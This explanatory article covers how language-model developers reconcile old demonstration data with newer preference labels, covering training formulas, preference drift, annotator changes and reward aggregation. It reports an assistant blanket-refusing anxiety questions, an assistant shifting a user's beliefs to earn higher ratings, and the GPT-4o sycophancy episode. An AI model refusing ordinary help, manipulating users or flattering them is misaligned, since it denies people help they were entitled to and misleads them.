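# Resolving Conflicts Between Old Demonstration Data and New Human Preferences

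## What are old demonstrations and new preferences, and how does one model learn from both?

A large language model learns to answer people in stages, from data that different people produced at different times. It first imitates a large amount of existing text and example answers. Its developer then adjusts it toward answers that people judge to be better. The older material is called legacy data, and the norms, rules or annotators behind it may have changed since it was collected. Newer judgments can contradict it, and the same model has to learn from both.

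Suppose a company's example answers decline every question about anxiety. A user writes that anxiety is ruining their sleep and work, and the model replies that it can't assist with mental health and that they should see a professional. A year later, the company shows pairs of answers to new reviewers, who prefer a reply that suggests breathing exercises, talking with trusted friends and calling a helpline in a crisis. The company now has many examples of refusal and a smaller set of preferences for careful, practical help. This case adapts an example from *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025), in which the old refusals came from a public preference dataset and a simulated rule change replaced the new reviewers.

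### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, code, mathematics and other documents from the tokens before it. This teaches the model what people write, including much that a developer would not want it to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

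Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the pretrained model to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of behavior to imitate, such as a written answer to a prompt. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and later to rank the model's answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

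Preference optimization uses those rankings to train a model to favor the answers people prefer. Its basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. A developer can train the model on the pairs directly or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

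Two open recipes from 2026 show how much the amounts of data have grown. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that started from a public pretrained model.

| Model | Pretraining | Demonstrations | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | GPT-3, already trained | about 13,000 prompts | 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, 31,000 more for reinforcement learning |
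| Instella-MoE (Liu and colleagues) | 7.1 trillion tokens | about 2.9 million examples | 150,000 pairs |
| Rufus-Air (Chang and colleagues) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, already trained | 9.01 million examples | 75,815 prompts, scored by a reward model |

Demonstration sets vary widely in size. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a final SFT set of fewer than 100,000 examples, while the public Dolci-Instruct collection, as used in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), has 1.94 million usable demonstrations and about 259,000 training pairs. Both are tiny next to pretraining datasets. For the open model SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of intermediate training and 37.5 billion of everything later, or about 0.3% of the total. For Olmo 3, the share is about 0.7%. Even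 so, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that SFT largely sets the values a model expresses.

"Human preferences" is often a loose description of the newer data. Each Instella-MoE pair contains an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the label reflects which model wrote the answer rather than a reviewer's choice. The order of the stages also varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes SFT after reinforcement learning for three of the sizes, using demonstrations generated mostly by other developers' models. Whether data counts as old therefore depends on the norms it reflects, and its place in the training sequence is a poor guide to that.

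### The formulas, and where the old data enters

SFT minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the demonstrated answer's probability, averaged over all demonstrations. A demonstration with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. If every demonstration about anxiety is a refusal, the model lowers its loss by refusing such prompts. The formula has no term for who wrote the answer, when they wrote it, or what rule they followed.

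Preference pairs need another formula, because a pair shows only which of two answers someone liked better. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$:

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards of answers 1 and 2 to the same prompt. The probability that a reviewer prefers answer 1 is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. This equals $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for answer 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a network that estimates these rewards. Its developer trains it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible by minimizing the average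 of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

That is the average reward of the model's answers, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that developers usually take after SFT. $D_{\text{KL}}$ averages, over the model's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring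 replies. As a side effect, the penalty also protects whatever norms the reference model picked up from old demonstrations.

How strongly it protects them follows from the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the anxiety example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model refuses 99% of the time and helps 1% of the time. Reviewers prefer practical help in 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward 2 points higher for helping than for refusing. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model helps only about 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it helps about 36% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. Helping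 becomes more likely than refusing only when its reward lead exceeds about 4.6 times $\beta$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the loss becomes

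$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))\big)\right]$$

Here $g(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how much probability an answer has gained relative to the reference model, on a log scale. For each pair, we subtract the rejected answer's $g$ from the preferred answer's, multiply the difference by $\beta$, and convert the result into a probability with $\sigma$. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. Training pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly on pairs where the rejected answer still has the higher $g$.

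The measure counts *change since the reference*. In the anxiety example with $\beta=1$, a model that has gone from helping 1% of the time to 7% already matches the reviewers' 88% preference, although it still refuses nearly everyone. This design remains in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by DPO with a reference model.

Old data also influences the model in other ways. Preference optimization normally starts from the SFT weights, so even a method that drops the reference model, such as SimPO, begins with the old behavior. Some developers also deliberately mix old text back into training. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards predicting pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks. The Index SLM developers got their best SFT results when about 60% of the tokens that count toward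 the loss came from instruction data and the rest came from replayed pretraining text.

### Why old and new data disagree

As norms change, people who once wanted a chatbot to avoid mental health may later want it to help. This change over time in which answers people prefer is called preference drift. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to new information, social influence and cultural trends. The paper also includes changes in whom a developer asks, but those belong under a separate cause because the answers can change without anyone changing their mind.

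Old and new data can also differ because different annotators, the people who write or label the data, produced them. Of the InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. A developer who hires clinicians in one country will collect different judgments about anxiety, even on the same day. Even within the InstructGPT team, labelers agreed only 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out groups with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the groups came from one screened team, so it is weak evidence about people outside that team.

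Rules change too, sometimes without any change in people or norms. Developers revise their written policies on model behavior when regulations or their own tolerance for risk shift. For InstructGPT, labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeler could follow both sets of instructions correctly and give opposite judgments on the same risky request.

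Real disagreement between old and new labels is different from labeling error. A reviewer who misreads a prompt, clicks the wrong button or misapplies a rule they accept would correct the label on a second look. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but real disagreement remains, and the standard formulas cannot distinguish the two. Son and colleagues point out that DPO assumes a reward that never changes, so a change in preferences appears in training as label noise. Suppose 800 old labels favor refusal and 200 new ones favor help, all on the same pair of answers. The Bradley–Terry fit gives refusal an 80% chance of being preferred, as if one undecided population had produced every label. Ten times as many labels in the same proportion would make the estimate more precise, but it would still not describe either the old reviewers or the new ones.

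In practice, the causes mix. In the 2026 conference version of *The Realignment Problem*, Sen Sharma and colleagues warn that relabeling under revised guidelines introduces ambiguity and drift in how annotators read the rules, so a change of rules can also produce disagreement between annotators and plain mistakes. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, distinguishes forgetting, in which a model loses a behavior that its developer still wants, from conflict, in which two active norms are incompatible. Most existing methods address only forgetting. A model that keeps its old behavior despite the new reviewers' preferences has the opposite problem, and methods that preserve old behavior will make it worse.

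### Where old data persists

Old demonstrations persist most visibly in stored datasets. Developers reuse public data heavily. For example, Chang and colleagues drew every demonstration for Rufus-Air from 17 public datasets, kept the records as released and commissioned no new human annotation. Several of those datasets contain answers from earlier models, including DeepSeek-V2-Chat and Mixtral-8x22B, so a new model can pick up habits from older ones. A developer can give old examples less weight, delete them, or relabel them under the new rules, as the method TRACE from *The Realignment Problem* does. Editing a dataset affects later training runs but doesn't change models already trained on it.

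A reward model also preserves old preferences. It keeps scoring answers by the judgments it was fitted to, even if someone later corrects every label in the dataset. The remedy is to refit or replace it. For the last stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a 2022 collection of human comparisons, and used a separate open reward model to score fresh answers. The norms in that stage therefore came from whatever preferences had shaped the reward model. Those preferences may not have differed much from HH-RLHF's, since the reward model's average score was higher for HH-RLHF's preferred answers (−4.23) than for its rejected ones (−8.41). DPO has no separate reward model, but its frozen reference model needs the same attention.

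The influence of old demonstrations is hardest to remove from the model's weights, because deleting a file doesn't change them. A later model can also inherit those weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model that began with compatible weights from its predecessor and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens. That much training may have overwritten most of the inherited behavior, but a clean dataset alone wouldn't prove it. Changing the weights takes further training, either toward the new preferences or as unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data or behavior. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a dilemma for developers, who risk destroying useful abilities if they train only on new data but can't afford to repeat full retraining every time a policy changes.

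## When the two disagree, which should a model follow?

Before training the model further, a developer has to decide whether the new preferences should override the old demonstrations. Often they should, but not just because they are newer. It helps to start by treating both demonstrations and preference labels as evidence of how people want the model to behave. Demonstrators usually try to show good behavior and reviewers usually pick the better answer, but both make mistakes. How much each source should count then depends on how often it is wrong and whether both address the same question.

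### Demonstrations first, preferences second

Robotics has a well-developed version of this idea. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, a method in which a person first steers a robot through a task and then compares movements that the robot proposes. The method assumes that the person's wishes amount to a reward function, which gives every possible movement a score:

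$$R(\xi) = w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a whole movement, $\Phi(\xi)$ lists measurable features such as the arm's average distance from its goal, and $w$ holds the weight that the person places on each feature. The robot can compute the features but has to learn the weights. At the start, DemPref treats all weight vectors up to length one as equally likely. The demonstrations then change that belief:

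$$P(w\mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\, w\cdot\sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the demonstrated movements. Weights that give those movements high scores become more probable, and $\beta_D$ sets how far to trust the demonstrator. At zero, the demonstrations have no effect. The result serves as the prior, or starting belief, for the comparison stage. Each answer then multiplies the belief by the probability that a person with weights $w$ would have given it:

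$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P_{\text{old}}(w)\;\sigma\big(R(\xi_{\text{chosen}})-R(\xi_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment of the method, sets $\beta_D$ to 0.02, while the implicit value for comparisons is 1. It therefore treats demonstrations as much noisier evidence than comparisons.

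Even noisy demonstrations greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. In simulations of driving, a lunar landing and a robot arm, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the weights as well as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone, respectively. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, which is hard to steer, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that poor demonstrations concentrate the prior in the wrong place, which slows later learning.

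Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot trained with comparisons as better at the task (p = 0.02). The robot trained only on demonstrations often never reached for its goal. It had learned to avoid an obstacle too strongly, and in one of the test layouts that obstacle stood closer to the robot than it had in training. The assistant that refuses every question about anxiety has a similar problem, because it learned caution from examples that no longer fit.

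Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in later comparisons, so the person could reject it for something better. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. A developer could do much the same by showing new reviewers old example answers alongside fresh ones.

DemPref uses preferences after demonstrations, but this order does not give preferences more authority. Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because a robot that already has a demonstration can choose more informative questions. Once all the data are collected, multiplying the same probabilities in any order gives the same belief. Training a language model in stages does not guarantee the same result regardless of order.

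Comparisons aren't always accurate either. Bıyık and colleagues showed that under an earlier rule for choosing questions, a pair of identical movements is ideal because the person's answer is unpredictable. They replaced it with a rule that also favors questions people can answer confidently, and participants found the new questions easier to answer.

If both sources reflect one reward function, there is good reason to use both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources with different ambiguities narrow down the reward further together than either does alone. The assumption of a single reward function was safe in the robot study, because the same person gave the demonstrations and the comparisons within about half an hour. It is less safe for legacy data, which can be years older than the preferences that contradict it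 and may come from other people.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Multiplying probabilities works only if the assumptions behind each one are roughly right. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices assigns an equally high probability to her preferring cake. At least one of these methods has a wrong model of Alice. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation.

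Suppose there is a third possibility, pasta. Alice's words have a likelihood of 0.99 if she wants toast, 0.01 if she wants pasta and 0.00001 if she wants cake. For her past choices, the figures for toast and cake are swapped. If all three were equally plausible at first, multiplying the likelihoods gives pasta a probability of about 83%, even though both sources count against it. This happens because each source counts far more heavily against the option the other supports. In the same way, a developer who combines old refusals with new preferences for practical help could infer that people want a vague answer that neither group would have chosen.

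Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a conflict of this kind should make a system less certain. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with the behavior that each reward function produces:

1. It draws a random mixing proportion, such as 30% toast and 70% cake.
2. It simulates an agent that follows one reward function or the other in that proportion.
3. It finds a single reward function that would explain the mixed behavior.
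4. It repeats these steps to build up a range of plausible reward functions.

The method guarantees that following any reward function in this range achieves at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original functions. If the two original functions lead to the same behavior on some feature, every function in the range leads to that behavior too. This helps if the original functions are right, but it also preserves any mistake they share.

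In a small simulated kitchen, an agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. When one reward function favored cake and the other favored toast, the agent was supposed to make dough, which suited both, and then stop. MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let one reward overwhelm the other, but they sometimes led the agent to do nothing. Plain MIRD did badly when both original functions might be partly wrong and the agent should have saved its flour for pasta. The test used simple rewards and a world with known rules, and scaling the method up could take a lot of computation. Language model developers can still apply the same idea when they can't tell which source is wrong, by favoring answers that both old and new reviewers would accept and asking people about the rest.

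### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to choose between answers A and B and initially thinks they are equally likely to be right. Each demonstration favors the right answer with probability 0.6, and each preference judgment does so with probability 0.9. Ten demonstrations favor A and two judgments favor B.

Each demonstration multiplies the odds for A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each judgment multiplies the odds for B by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If all twelve pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of B against A are

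$$9^2 : 1.5^{10} = 81 : 57.7$$

so B has a probability of 81/138.7, or 0.58. Two judgments narrowly outweigh ten demonstrations, and an eleventh demonstration would tip the balance to A. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Odds, B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence is independent | 81 : 57.7 | 0.58 |
| Judgments are right only 80% of the time | 16 : 57.7 | 0.22 |
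| The ten demonstrations followed one guideline and count as one | 81 : 1.5 | 0.98 |
| The two judgments also followed one guideline | 9 : 1.5 | 0.86 |
| There is a 10% chance that the right answer has switched since the demonstrations | 81 : 7.8 | 0.91 |
| The demonstrations say nothing about the current norm | 81 : 1 | 0.99 |

The independence of the demonstrations matters most here. If ten contractors all refused to discuss anxiety because they followed the same instruction sheet, their answers reflect one decision by whoever wrote the sheet, but the SFT loss still counts all ten. Even a slight suspicion of a shared guideline should change the result a lot. If the developer gives such a guideline a prior probability of only 1%, the demonstrations' combined weight falls from 57.7 to about 2.9, and the probability of B rises to 0.97. Ten independent demonstrations with 60% accuracy would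 agree on the right answer only 0.6% of the time, so their unanimity is a sign of a common rule.

A change of norm is different because the old demonstrations may be excellent evidence of what people used to want, but the developer needs to know what they want now. If there is a 10% chance that the right answer has switched, even a million old demonstrations can favor A by no more than 9 to 1, which is the weight of a single new judgment. If the developer learns that the norm has definitely changed and the old answer has no bearing on the new one, the demonstrations should get no weight.

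### The case for the newer signal

People can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can produce one. Palan and colleagues make this point about robots, whose clumsy controls spoil many demonstrations. They add that what people do can differ from what they want, citing an earlier study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they did. Preference labels also apply to the model's own answers, so they can expose faults that no demonstrator thought to correct.

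Newer judgments may draw on more information too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish changes in what people value that come from learning and reflection from those that don't. If reviewers once favored refusals because they believed any advice about anxiety was dangerous, and later found that simple breathing exercises were safe and useful, their new judgment is better informed. They still want to help people without harming them, and following the newer data serves that aim.

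Some changes in preference involve no gain in knowledge. People may adopt a new way of life, drift away from old commitments, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the later preferences are then no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. There can still be a reason to follow them, because people have a right to change their minds and today's users have to live with the assistant. But this argument rests on autonomy, so it is weaker if someone else caused the change.

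### How an assistant can shape the preferences it learns from

The assistant itself may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this possibility with a model in which the person's outlook is part of the situation and the AI's actions can alter it. Most alignment methods maximize a total of the form

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

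where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the AI's action, and $\theta$ is the outlook from which the person judges the result. If outlooks never changed, there would be only one $\theta$. When they do change, someone has to decide whether the person's initial, current or final outlook should do the judging.

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the AI shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. If it instead uses the final Bob's ratings for every step, one step is enough.

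Going by Bob's initial outlook protects him only if he starts out as a skeptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one, and should he lose interest by chance, it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on his latest preferences may not release him, because a believer will ask for more of the same. They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

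| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Natural shifts | The outlooks the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those outlooks |
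| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how outlooks develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Can still favor clickbait, and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

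ParetoUD accepts a behavior only if it is at least as good, under every possible outlook, as having no AI. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, though the rule seems a fair way to settle a dispute between old and new norms. If a developer treats a refusal as equivalent to having no AI, and refusals are better than any other answer under the old norm, then every helpful answer about anxiety fails, however good it is under the new norm.

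These are toy examples with invented scores, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how people's outlooks change. The examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Even so, the researchers liken standard training on human feedback to the final-reward objective, because reviewers rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them. They suggest that this may explain sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

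On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

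The newer signal was feedback from people who used the product, and it still made the model worse. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The ratings and the live comparison both measured how much users liked the answers in the short term, so they were not independent in the sense used in the worked example, and one could hardly reveal an error in the other. The testers' doubts were a different kind of evidence and deserved more weight than their small number suggested.

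The case shows that a developer should ask what a new label measures before letting it override an old one. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment. It may reveal little about whether the advice was sound, or whether the same person would approve of it a month later. The case doesn't show that older preferences are generally better, because OpenAI changed several things at once and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

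### Preferences as evidence of norms and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment at all. When reviewers compare two answers, they are usually judging which one better meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, not necessarily which one they would personally enjoy more. A model trained on their labels learns an approximation of that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should instead be aligned with norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should agree on those norms.

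They give the example of a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most reviewers may say they would enjoy having one, but they may answer differently if asked whether it would be acceptable overall, because that question brings in legal and moral considerations. Old and new data can therefore conflict because reviewers were asked different questions, even though nobody has changed their mind, as with the two sets of instructions for InstructGPT's labelers.

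In the anxiety example, then, a developer should ask why the earlier reviewers preferred refusals, not which dataset is newer. Perhaps earlier models gave dangerous advice, and refusing was the best they could do. The standard would then be the same as before, but better models would now meet it by helping. Perhaps the company's lawyers had ordered the refusals, in which case the old labels are evidence of little besides a company rule. Or perhaps the reviewers believed that only a professional should ever discuss mental health. In that case the two groups of reviewers disagree about the norm itself, and more labels from either group won't resolve it.

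One objection is that appealing to norms raises the same problem, because people disagree about norms too, norms change, and we mainly learn what they are by asking people for their judgments. A developer that claims to follow the true standard of a good assistant may be imposing its own. Preferences about particular answers also capture things nobody has managed to write down, and they can show that an attractive principle works badly in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this objection. They offer no definitive list of norms for assistants and leave the choice to a collective process.

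The reply is right that reasons can't replace preferences, but that doesn't mean a developer should ignore the reasons. They help explain a conflict that labels alone only record. If a reviewer chooses a refusal and writes "this could hurt someone in a crisis," the developer can check that claim instead of guessing why the reviewer chose it.

### The cost of staying with old values

The arguments so far concern a single decision, but an assistant that keeps to old values may also slow down changes in its users. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk, which they call value lock-in. They represent a user's values as a point $V$ in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's picture of those values as another point, $M$. A third point, $E$, stands for the values that best fit current social conditions. At each step the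 assistant updates its picture:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly the assistant catches up. At 0.1, each new picture is 90% old picture and 10% current user. The user's values change as well:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \text{noise} + w_{\text{soc}}(\bar V_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w_{\text{learn}}(E_t - V_t)$$

Random exploration moves the user a little. Friends pull the user toward their average, $\bar V$, and experience pulls the user toward the values that now work best. The term with $\alpha$ is the assistant's influence, which pulls the user toward the person the assistant remembers. The authors call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", though it measures influence on the user more than alignment in the usual sense.

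If conditions drift at a constant speed, a single user ends up trailing them by a fixed distance:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\times \text{drift per step}$$

With the default settings ($\alpha$ = 0.1, $\lambda$ = 0.1 and $w_{\text{learn}}$ = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 steps without the assistant's influence. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 220 steps. An outdated picture of the user therefore does more harm when the assistant has more influence.

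The extreme case is an assistant that never updates. Suppose the best values suddenly move from 0 to 1 while the assistant's picture stays at 0. If we ignore friends and noise, the user settles permanently at $w_{\text{learn}}/(w_{\text{learn}}+\alpha)$, where the pull toward the new norm balances the pull toward the assistant's picture. With the default settings, that is one third of the way to the new norm.

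Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations, by default with 1,000 users and their assistants in a 60-dimensional space. Under steady drift, users did worse as the assistant's influence grew. After a sudden change in norms, populations with more influential assistants took longer to regain 90% of their earlier well-being, and recovery times rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. In one test with an extreme change, users with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 remained stuck and kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model trust an assistant that resembles them, even when both are out of date.

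Reducing the assistant's influence after a sudden change helped, but an assistant with a slow learning rate still retained what it had learned from the old user and later pulled the new user back toward it. Also raising the learning rate largely solved this. The authors warn that very fast updates could make a real system unstable.

The basic model describes a personal assistant that learns about one user, so it applies only indirectly to a model trained on legacy data. A more relevant extension adds a fixed set of developer values, which the assistant blends with what it has learned about the user. These values permanently pull every user toward the same point, however quickly the assistant learns. Old norms in a widely used model could have a similar effect if users are as easily influenced as the equations assume.

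That is a large assumption, and there are others. The paper does not estimate its main parameters from data on real users. Every simulated person has an assistant, all share the same settings, and values change by simple averaging, without the backlash that persuasion can provoke. Most importantly, the model treats the new conditions as the right ones to adapt to. Old values reduce well-being in the results partly because the measure of well-being includes that assumption. The paper acknowledges that a society can also drift toward something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights. In that case, the same equations would describe an assistant that helps people keep better values for longer.

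## What if the old and new data come from different people?

A change of annotators calls for a different response from a change of norms, which makes the old labels out of date. If only the annotators have changed, the old labels may still reflect what many of today's users prefer.

Take 1,000 preference pairs that all compare the same two answers to a question about anxiety. Answer A refuses and answer B gives practical help. The developer collected 900 of the pairs some years ago, and 80% of those favor A. Of the 100 new pairs, 90% favor B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses:

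| Labels | Pairs | Share favoring A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old group | 900 | 80% | 1.39 |
| New group | 100 | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 73% | about 1.0 |

The pooled reward matches neither group's preferences, but nearly all of the error falls on the new group. Its average loss on the old pairs is 0.51, barely above the minimum of 0.50. On the new pairs the loss is 1.21, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Preference optimization then exaggerates the majority's lead. A model that initially gives A and B equal probability, and trains on the pooled reward with $\beta = 0.1$, refuses more than 99.9% of the time after training. The developer would need more than 675 new pairs to make B the majority choice in the pooled data, so the outcome depends on how many labels each group happened to supply.

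Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity, the date and the labeling instructions can all be hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

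$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The rule counts how often an answer wins and ignores how much each person cares. In one of the paper's examples, a college admissions assistant learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for poorer students. If 80% of customers lose one unit of value from the information and 20% gain ten, the average customer gains 1.2 units, but the assistant still learns to leave it out.

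### Telling new people from new norms

The counts in the table fit two explanations equally well. Everyone may have come to favor practical help, or the first annotators might still choose refusals today. The most direct test is to bring back some of the old annotators and show them the same prompts and answers under the same instructions. If they still favor A 80% of the time, the change comes from using different annotators. If they now favor B 90% of the time, it comes from a shift in the norm. A result in between means both contributed. For example, if the old annotators now favor A half the time, 30 points of the 70-point fall would reflect changed minds and the other 40 would reflect a difference between the two groups.

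Often the old annotators are gone, and the developer has to rely on records. If both groups worked during some of the same months, comparing their labels from those months shows how much the groups differed, apart from any change over time. If the records include annotators' ages or countries, the developer can do a rougher check by reweighting the new labels to match the makeup of the old group and seeing whether the gap closes. This only works if the recorded traits explain the disagreement. If one group gave all the old labels and another gave all the new ones, and there are no other records, no analysis of the labels can tell whether they differ because the people are different or because preferences changed.

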